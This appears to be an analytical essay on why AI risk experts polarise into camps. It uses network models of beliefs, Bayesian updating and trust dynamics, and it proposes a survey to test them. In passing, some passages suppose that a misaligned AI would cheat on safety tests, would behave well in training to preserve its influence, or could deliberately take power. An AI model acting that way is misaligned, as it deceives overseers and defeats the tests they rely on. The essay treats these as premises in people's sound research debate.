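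A hidden cause can produce two camps only if θ itself has two peaks, so it doesn't explain the camps away. A bell-shaped trait, such as a mild tendency to worry, would not produce them. Marsman and colleagues simulated 10,000 people answering 20 questions, repeating this 25 times at each of a range of link strengths, and fitted a hidden factor with a bell-shaped distribution. The fit was good up to a βω of about 0.054 and detectably wrong by about 0.066, close to 0.05, where θ splits. Allowing the factor to be a mixture of two bell curves improved the fit when links were strong. So if researchers found two clear peaks in experts' answers, they could reject a bell-shaped common cause, but not one that divides experts into two groups, such as having trained in one research community or another.

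Networks with unequal links are also equivalent to hidden-factor models, but with several factors instead of one. Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, note that for continuous answers, a single factor should produce a network in which every pair of nodes is linked. A missing link is therefore evidence against a single common cause, but it is weak evidence in practice because the usual methods of estimating networks set small links to zero.

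Changing one belief directly in an experiment is a better way to tell a network from a common cause. The other beliefs should change too if they are linked, but not if they only share a cause. Coppock and Green found that opinion pieces changed views on one issue but not on others, as a common cause predicts, although unrelated issues would give the same result. The test fails if changing a belief also changes the shared cause. For example, an argument about one AI risk might lower someone's trust in AI companies generally, which would shift their views on other risks even without direct links between those views.

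Marsman and colleagues also describe a third way to get the same answers, through selection. In a model by Kruis and Maris, beliefs are independent in the whole population, but people with more one-sided answers are more likely to enter the sample. With the right entry rule, the sample's answers follow the Ising distribution exactly.

Selection into a sample would have to be severe to create two camps by itself. For ten independent yes-or-no beliefs to look like a network with βω = 0.1, where two peaks are barely visible, someone who gave the same answer to all ten questions would have to be about 150 times as likely to enter the sample as someone who split five and five. Fewer than 2% of people would then get in. Even a ratio of 12 to 1 produces a correlation of only 0.08 between any two beliefs. A panel that invites people because they hold strong overall positions might come close to such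 a ratio, but an open survey probably doesn't.

### Moving apart on the same evidence

Two people can see the same evidence and each rationally become more convinced of what they already thought, if they disagree about a further fact that changes what the evidence means. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show this in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how hypotheses and data depend on one another. Unlike attitude networks, these describe a person's view of the world rather than the forces within their mind.

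Suppose an AI model passes every safety test. This suggests that alignment is easy if AI is only a tool, but it might suggest the opposite if AI is agentic, because a badly aligned agent would have reason to cheat on the tests, while a well-aligned one would make ordinary mistakes without hiding them. The example below illustrates this with invented probabilities that both people in it accept.

| | Alignment hard | Alignment easy |
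|---|---|---|
| AI is an agent | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| AI is a tool | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Each number is the chance of a perfect test record in that case. Ana starts out 90% confident that AI is an agent and 70% confident that alignment is hard, while Bo starts at 10% and 30%. Both treat the two questions as independent beforehand. If both update correctly on the perfect record, Ana's credence in hard alignment rises to 76% and Bo's falls to 15%. Ana also becomes slightly more confident that AI is an agent (94%), and Bo slightly less (9.6%).

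More test records would drive Ana and Bo further apart. After many perfect records, only two possibilities remain plausible, agentic AI with hard alignment and tool AI with easy alignment, because each record had a probability of 0.9 under either one. Each person's credence in hard alignment then equals their credence in agentic AI, and both have log-odds equal to the sum of that person's original log-odds on the two questions. This puts Ana at 95% and Bo at 5%.

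In a whole population, this process can turn one peak into two. Suppose people's original log-odds on each question follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.2, independently of one another. The distribution of credences on each question then has a single peak, because the variance of the log-odds, 1.44, is below 2. Adding each person's log-odds on the two questions doubles the variance to 2.88, and the distribution of credences now has peaks at about 8% and 92%. But the peaks are only about 20% higher than the dip between them, and the log-odds still follow a single bell curve. The evidence has aligned people's answers to the two questions and widened the spread of opinion, but it has not sorted people into separate groups.

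In *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, Freeborn (2024) studies populations of ideally rational agents of this kind. "Factionalization" means that the agents move further apart on several beliefs and that those beliefs become correlated across the population. Freeborn shows that when all the agents update on the same evidence, they either converge or factionalize, and their beliefs cannot spread out in every direction. Ana and Bo's case fits this result because each person ends up with two equal credences.

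A small change in the assumptions could end the disagreement. If a perfect record had a probability of 0.9 under one of the surviving possibilities and 0.85 under the other, a hundred perfect records would favour the first by about 300 to 1, and Ana and Bo would both come to accept it. Evidence about whether AI is an agent would also lead them to agree. In a network with strong consistency pressure, someone could stay on the wrong side for a long time despite such evidence.

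In *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), the same three researchers simulated a class of Bayesian models and found this kind of divergence relatively common. Their 2014 paper also reports an experiment in which people tended to update their beliefs in the directions the rational account predicted.

Cook and Lewandowsky (2016, *Rational Irrationality*) fitted Bayesian networks to data on how people responded when told about the scientific consensus on climate change. The networks included support for free markets and trust in climate scientists. The information raised acceptance of human-caused warming among Australians, including supporters of free markets. In the United States it lowered acceptance among the strongest supporters of free markets. In the fitted network, this drop came from a small number of people who actively distrusted climate scientists. A small group moving away from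 the consensus widens disagreement without splitting the population into two camps.

### Whom people trust and talk to

Distrust can create two camps when people distrust those who disagree with them. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulate scientists who gather evidence, share it and do better if they believe the truth. Each scientist treats a colleague's evidence as less certain the more their beliefs differ. Those who doubt a promising new option stop testing it, so they produce no evidence that could change their minds, and they discount the results of those who keep testing. The community can settle into two groups with stable opposing beliefs, even though everyone wants to know the truth and each has a belief about only one question.

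In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) extend their model to several beliefs. The beliefs can be about unrelated subjects, but scientists in the model judge whom to trust by how far they agree across all of them. Factions form whose members agree on every subject. The model therefore produces both features of two camps, clusters on each question and correlation between questions, even though the beliefs are not linked in anyone's mind.

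For AI, this explanation predicts that views should line up even on questions with no logical connection, such as how soon AGI will arrive and whether AIs deserve moral concern. In Field's survey, the statement about moral concern barely correlated with the others, which is slight evidence against the explanation. An experiment could also test it by giving people evidence without naming the source. This should shrink the factions if distrust maintains them, but make little difference if pressure for consistency does.

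People may also link two questions because the same argument bears on both. Instrumental convergence, for example, supports both "AI will resist control" and "alignment is hard". *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2018) simulates people who each believe some arguments from a list. A person's attitude to an issue is the sum of the arguments they believe, adding those for it and subtracting those against it. If two issues depend on four equally weighted arguments each and share two of them, and people believe each argument or not at random, the two attitudes correlate at 0.5. The distribution of each attitude still has one central peak, because each attitude is a sum of independent parts.

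In one model, two camps appear once people prefer to talk to those who agree with them. At each step, two people meet, and if their attitudes are close enough, the listener adopts the speaker's view of one argument chosen at random. Like-minded people pass each other arguments that mostly favour their side, until each group believes a different set. Opinions on a single issue then cluster around two positions, and opinions on issues that share arguments become correlated. People are biased only in whom they talk to. They all weigh arguments the same way, and nobody resists an argument because it conflicts with what they already think. If this is why experts disagree, exposing each side to the other's arguments should reduce the disagreement, but months of discussion in the Forecasting Research Institute's projects changed few minds.

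*Rational Polarization*, by the philosopher Dorst, objects to using such models to show that polarization is rational. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's current credence must equal the average credence they expect to have later. Ana's 70% before the first test meets this condition, because she has a 78% chance of seeing a perfect record and rising to 76%, and a 22% chance of seeing a flawed one and falling to 50%, which averages 70%. She and Bo may diverge, but neither can expect in advance to become more convinced.

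Real polarization is often predictable. Someone choosing between a job in AI safety research and one building AI products might correctly expect to become more worried in the first job and less worried in the second. Dorst argues that standard Bayesian assumptions make such foreseeable shifts irrational, whatever people's background beliefs and whomever they trust, and lists the accounts of Jern's group and of O'Connor and Weatherall among those with this problem. Dorst makes the same point in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* about how people sort into ideological groups. Dorst still thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but only if we give up some of the standard assumptions.

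## What the models predict for credences on takeoff, alignment difficulty and agency

Suppose each expert answers yes or no to three claims: takeoff will be fast, alignment is hard, and advanced AI will be agentic. Every pair of beliefs has a positive link of the same strength, ω, and the evidence favours neither answer to any of the claims. This is the smallest network in which mutual support between beliefs can split experts into two camps, and it is small enough to work out by hand.

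### Three beliefs

The energy is −3ω for each of the two unanimous sets of answers and +ω for each of the six mixed ones, so each unanimous set is exp(4βω) times as likely as any mixed set. Only one set has no yes answers, while three have exactly one, so people with no yes answers outnumber those with one when exp(4βω) is greater than 3, or when βω exceeds ln(3)/4 (about 0.275). The table gives the percentage of people by number of yes answers.

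| βω | None | One | Two | Three | Correlation between any two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 16.6 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 16.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 21.3 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 21.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.275 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 31.1 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 31.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 39.3 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 39.3 | 0.71 |

To split, a network of three beliefs needs links about three times as strong as a network of ten does. But an expert's real view has more than three parts. If someone breaks each of the three questions into four narrower beliefs, and all twelve are linked to one another, the threshold for splitting is a link strength of only 0.077.

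The last column limits what a survey of this kind could show. When people divide evenly on each question and all the correlations equal r, the share who give three matching answers is (1 + 3r)/4, whatever produced the correlations. The distribution has two peaks when r is above 1/3, so finding two peaks would add nothing to what the correlations already show. Coherent reasoning or a shared cause would give the same row of the table if it produced the same correlations. At a correlation of 0.25, Field's cut-off for drawing a link, the distribution would not have two peaks, with 22% of people at each end and 28% in each of the two middle groups.

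Balanced evidence is also unrealistic, because most surveyed experts give low estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the evidence would lead a person with no links between the claims to say yes to each one 30% of the time. Without links, 34% of people say no to all three claims and 3% say yes to all three. With βω at 0.6, those shares rise to 80% and 6%, and only 4% say yes to exactly two, so there is still a small second peak at three yes answers. If AI experts fit this model, they should form a large relaxed group and a small worried one, with few people in between.

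### Do the three links exist?

Experts' arguments about AI only partly support the assumption that the links are equal, positive and mutual. Experts argue most about the link between takeoff and alignment difficulty.

One argument that faster takeoff makes alignment harder is that it leaves less time to correct mistakes, which Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes as a general danger of very rapid progress. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years, or possibly months, and thinks this makes alignment harder. Another argument is that developers will probably use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, as *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* proposes, and big jumps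 between generations would make that less likely to work.

In *Three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed*, David Manheim objects that how hard a problem is differs from how long people have to solve it. He describes a spectrum of alignment difficulty. At the easy end, AI systems learn good enough goals without special effort. In the middle, developers can align them with methods they have yet to work out. At the hard end, only a mathematical proof of safety would do, and nobody can currently produce one. Each possibility is compatible with fast or slow takeoff. If alignment is very hard and takeoff is slow, governments have some chance of preventing disaster while work on AI continues.

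A commenter on Manheim's post replied that even the intrinsic difficulty of alignment is linked to takeoff speed, because the pessimistic case relies on a sudden jump in ability that breaks whatever had kept weaker systems correctable. The commenter also noted that people use one analogy for both claims. Human intelligence rose abruptly, so AI's might too, and humans then began to ignore the goals that evolution had shaped them to pursue, so AI might ignore ours. If the analogy is what connects the two beliefs, refuting it should weaken both, while evidence against fast takeoff that has nothing to do with evolution should not change the belief about alignment. Christiano rejects the analogy for both claims. He thinks natural selection is a weak guide to AI training because developers can shape training deliberately, as breeders do with animals.

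Even people who know the arguments well disagree about whether this link matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Collier argues in a review, *More Was Possible*, that the book's case depends on fast takeoff, since continuous progress would give people more than one chance to get alignment right. Max Harms disagrees in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, and thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI improves slowly. He compares the situation to a single attempt at deflecting an asteroid, where failure is final however much people have learned from earlier spacecraft. In reply, Collier conceded that the review had used too extreme a version of the claim, but maintained that the book's scenario needs a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems.

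Collier and Harms differ in the strength of the links between their beliefs (ω), as well as in the beliefs themselves. If Harms gave up fast takeoff, his view of alignment should hardly change, but the same change would make Collier more hopeful about alignment. A network estimated from both of them would give them a single link strength that fits neither.

There are also arguments on both sides about whether agency makes alignment harder. Christiano argues that, at some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would all perform well in training, because doing so preserves their influence. Good behaviour would then be weak evidence about an AI's goals. But the systems at the easy end of Manheim's spectrum have good goals, so someone can consistently expect both agentic AI and easy alignment.

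The reverse combination also has defenders. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Later that year they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others who had forecast superintelligence within years. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current path, AIs will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss. Narayanan and Kapoor are less alarmed because they expect other means of control to work.

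The main argument for linking agency and takeoff is self-improvement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years and calls its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". Christiano thinks AIs will get better at improving themselves gradually, with no special threshold, and will also speed up alignment research. This speedup counts against a positive link between agency and hard alignment, because an AI that can work on its own is also a capable research assistant.

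These doubts matter because the threshold for two peaks rises from 0.275 to 0.441 if one of the three links is missing. If one link is negative and as strong as the other two, no amount of pressure produces two peaks.

Most of these arguments also run in one direction. Writers reason from fast takeoff to hard alignment, but none of those cited above reasons the other way. The models need influence in both directions. That could still occur if experts who become pessimistic about alignment then find sudden takeoff easier to believe, but reading the arguments can't establish whether experts' beliefs change in this way.

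### What a 10% credence means to the model

An Ising node is on or off, but an expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. There are several ways to convert between the two, and 10% can count as extreme, mild or on the worried side depending on the method.

| Credence | Yes or no, divided at 50% | Yes or no, divided at 5% | Probability, rescaled from −1 to 1 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
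| 0.1% | −1 | −1 | −0.998 | −6.9 |
| 1% | −1 | −1 | −0.98 | −4.6 |
| 10% | −1 | +1 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| 60% | +1 | +1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 90% | +1 | +1 | +0.8 | +2.2 |

On the rescaled probability, an answer of 10% is nearly as extreme as one of 0.1%. In log-odds, 10% is mild, much closer to 50% than to 0.1%. If the question is whether the danger is worth taking seriously, 10% might count as a firm yes. The philosopher Will MacAskill, quoted in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the possibility of a very large software-driven leap in AI ability "very seriously", by which he means a probability of 10% to 20%, but dividing answers at 50% would record him as a no.

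The predictions change with the conversion. With yes-or-no stances, the model gives the two unanimous camps in the first table.

Any positive link makes 0% and 100% the most common answers to each question, if the nodes are rescaled probabilities that multiply in the energy function and unlinked credences would spread evenly from 0% to 100%. But the effect is weak. At βω = 0.6, where 79% of people with yes-or-no beliefs would answer all three questions the same way, answers of 0% or 100% are only about 15% more common than answers of 50%. Researchers could easily miss this in a survey.

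Log-odds behave differently because they have no upper or lower limit. Multiplying them would favour ever more extreme answers, so the model needs another term to limit them. Assuming that each person's log-odds would follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 without links, positive links widen the curve and correlate the answers, but the distribution keeps a single peak at every strength for which it exists. At βω = 0.4 the variance of each answer is 2.14, just above the point at which the same distribution has two peaks when plotted as percentages. At 0.5 the distribution no longer exists, and credences move towards certainty.

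A single wide peak in log-odds would refute the yes-or-no version of the theory and fit the log-odds version, so anyone testing the theory has to choose a version beforehand. The best way to choose is probably to ask people. A survey could ask respondents for their credence and which side of the question they feel they are on, then find the credence at which most people switch sides. That point may be near 50% for takeoff and far lower for catastrophe. If people don't feel they are on a side, the model may not apply to them.

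### What each explanation expects

Experts' answers about takeoff, alignment difficulty and agency could also correlate because experts reason coherently from shared evidence, because a common cause affects all three answers, or because experts learn mainly from people they trust or talk to. These rival explanations make different predictions about other observations.

| Observation | Attitude network | Coherent reasoning | Shared cause | Trust and conversation |
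|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | Among the most engaged only | Only if people disagree about a further fact | At any level of engagement, if the cause itself divides people in two | Where people hear mainly from their own side |
| Mixed profiles | Rare among the engaged | As common as conditional credences imply | Rarer the stronger the cause | Rare, even on unrelated questions |
| Changes of mind | Abrupt in the engaged, gradual in others | In proportion to the evidence | On all questions, when the cause changes | After a change of colleagues or sources |
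| An argument about one belief | Fails, or spreads widely | Spreads as far as conditional credences imply | Stays with that belief | Depends on who makes it |
| More debate without new evidence | Widens the gap | Changes little | Changes little | Depends on whether the camps mix |

The nearest evidence on engagement is Field's finding that people who knew more about AI safety were less inclined to call the risks overstated. This is a shift to one side, whereas the network model predicts movement to both. But Field also found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning. Each side may know its own literature best, in which case measuring only familiarity with safety research would miss the engaged sceptics. Among the general public, the predicted pattern held for COVID-19 vaccines but not for politics.

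Some experts have mixed profiles. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual progress and controllable tools but consider alignment unsolved, and in 2022 Christiano was sceptical about sharp jumps but saw a good chance of AI deliberately taking power. A few such cases don't refute the model, which predicts mixed profiles for 21% of people at βω = 0.6, compared with 75% when there are no links. People who write about their disagreements may also have unusual combinations of views. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* observes that discussion of AI safety tends to focus on very hard or very easy alignment and overlook the cases in between. That could mean that few experts hold intermediate views, or only that such views are less interesting to write about.

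In the three-belief model with βω = 0.6, someone who says no to all three claims has an 8% chance of changing their answer each time they reconsider one. After one answer has changed, the next change is slightly more likely to be a second yes (52%) than a return to no on the first. About a third of people who change one answer reach yes on all three claims before returning to no on all three. The model therefore predicts that some engaged experts will reverse all three beliefs within a short time. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel found mostly small changes in a year, although its question about AI's overall impact was not one of the three claims.

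Christiano is as engaged as anyone. According to a participant in the discussion *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he now puts the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40%, where "slow" means that the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If this report is right, he has moved towards the fast side on takeoff without changing camps, since he already thought the danger was high. One person's revision can't decide between the explanations, but it is an example of the kind of data needed.

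There is little direct evidence from AI on the prediction that an argument which changes one belief also changes others. Field's reading experiment could have tested this, because participants rated the nine statements both before and after reading, but its groups were too small. In politics, Coppock and Green used much larger samples and found that arguments mostly changed views only on the issue they addressed, which favours a shared cause of the beliefs or no connection between them.

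The evidence from debate fits the network model least well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, weeks of discussion narrowed the gap between the two groups slightly instead of widening it. The participants were already far apart and highly engaged, so more attention may not have been able to polarise them further, and many met arguments that were new to them. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* notes that the two groups also had different cruxes, so settling one group's doubts would often not persuade the other. A fairer test would use moderately engaged people and have some rehearse what they already know while others do something unrelated.

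### A survey that could tell them apart

The survey should recruit experts without regard to their opinions, include people who rarely think about AI risk as well as those who work on it, and question them several times over a year or two. In each round, the experts would give their credences in the three claims, with takeoff, difficulty and agency carefully defined. Alignment difficulty needs two questions, one about how hard the problem is in itself and one about how hard it is to solve in the time available, because only the second depends almost by definition on takeoff speed.

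Respondents would also give conditional credences, such as the chance that alignment is hard given fast takeoff and given slow takeoff. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* is a useful template. It asked reviewers for rough probabilities on loosely defined claims, on the grounds that even rough numbers are better than words like "plausible". Experts who find precise forecasts artificial may be willing to answer questions like these.

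Conditional credences allow a test that ordinary surveys don't. Suppose someone gives fast takeoff 80%, and gives hard alignment 60% if takeoff is fast and 40% if it is slow. By the law of total probability, their overall credence in hard alignment should be 56%. If they say about 56%, coherent reasoning is enough to explain the link between their views on takeoff and alignment. If they say 80%, their answer is 24 points higher than their conditional credences imply. The network model predicts such gaps towards a person's own side, and predicts larger ones in people who feel more need for consistency. Pressure for consistency could also distort the conditional credences, so it would help to collect those in an earlier round than the overall ones.

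The survey also has to measure how strongly people feel a need for consistency, because in the network theory, conflict among beliefs matters only when a person attends to it. Dalege and colleagues suggest that this attention may depend partly on a person's need for closure. People with a high need for closure dislike questions with several possible answers and get irritated when one member of a group disagrees with everyone else. The survey could measure this trait before mentioning AI, then ask respondents how much a conflict among their own views on AI would bother them. A few unrelated questions on the same scale would identify people who tend to choose extreme answers whatever the question.

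The next test is an experiment in which a random half of respondents spend several minutes considering how their three answers fit together, while the rest consider each question separately. Some people in each half then read a good argument about takeoff alone. If it raises the credence in fast takeoff by ten points, the person in the example should raise their credence in hard alignment by two. If the answers are linked only by a shared cause that the argument doesn't affect, credence in hard alignment should not rise. Under strong consistency pressure, either the argument hardly changes the credence in fast takeoff, or the credence in hard alignment rises by much more than two points. Both outcomes should be more common among people who considered how their answers fit together.

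If answers vary between rounds with a standard deviation of 15 points for unrelated reasons, a survey needs about 55 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point spillover. For a two-point spillover, it needs about 880 in each group. A survey of several hundred experts could therefore detect strong consistency pressure, but it would be too small to reliably distinguish careful reasoning from a shared cause.

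The repeated rounds would show how people change. The network model predicts that engaged experts mostly keep their views, and that those who change do so on several questions between one round and the next. It would count against the model if gradual change were as common among engaged experts as among everyone else, or if a group of engaged experts stayed in the middle throughout despite reporting a strong need for consistency.

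### Trusting one's own view

If the model is right, experts should be wary of treating the consistency of their beliefs as a sign that they are correct. Suppose the evidence mildly favours the worried side, so that without links between the claims a person would say yes to each one 60% of the time. With βω at 0.6, once people's beliefs have settled, 62% say yes to every claim, 19% say no to every claim and 19% are mixed. So nearly one person in five holds a consistent view that the evidence counts against.

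The ratio of the two unanimous groups is about 3.4 to 1. It would be the same without links, since three independent judgements at odds of 6 to 4 multiply to the same figure. The links turn most of the mixed profiles into unanimous ones, but they do not improve the odds that people with unanimous profiles are right. Someone who counts the evidence for each belief, and then counts the agreement among the beliefs as a further reason, has counted the same evidence twice.

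Those odds apply only once people's views have settled, and in larger networks their starting point can matter for a very long time. If one expert first learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky's essays and another from a sceptical supervisor, that difference could be why they now disagree, even if both can give real arguments for their views. They would also find each other's views hard to follow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor remark that it is hard to understand one worldview when committed to another.

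But a well-connected worldview may be a good theory. Doctors who accept that germs cause disease also believe in hand-washing, sterile instruments and antibiotics, and nobody puts this down to a bias toward consistency. The beliefs are connected because the facts are, and a doctor who didn't see the connections would understand less. On this view, we should expect anyone who has thought about AI properly to have connected views on takeoff, alignment difficulty and agency, and unconnected views would need explaining.

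The two cases differ in whether each belief has been tested separately. Hand-washing reduces infections whether or not a doctor has a theory about why. Collier charges that Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis has become "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write AI by hand, and argued that its values would change drastically as it improved itself. Today's systems learn from data instead, and the book presents this as a reason to expect alien values. The conclusion survived the loss of one of its original arguments, as a belief in an entrenched network would. It would also survive if several sound arguments led to it. Harms's defence is close to this, since he holds that the central claims never needed a rapid takeoff.

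Persistence alone doesn't show which of these readings is right, but a commitment made in advance can help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI in the next decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. They add that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. An entrenched believer could make the same commitment and then find reasons to go back on it, so it becomes informative only when the evidence arrives.
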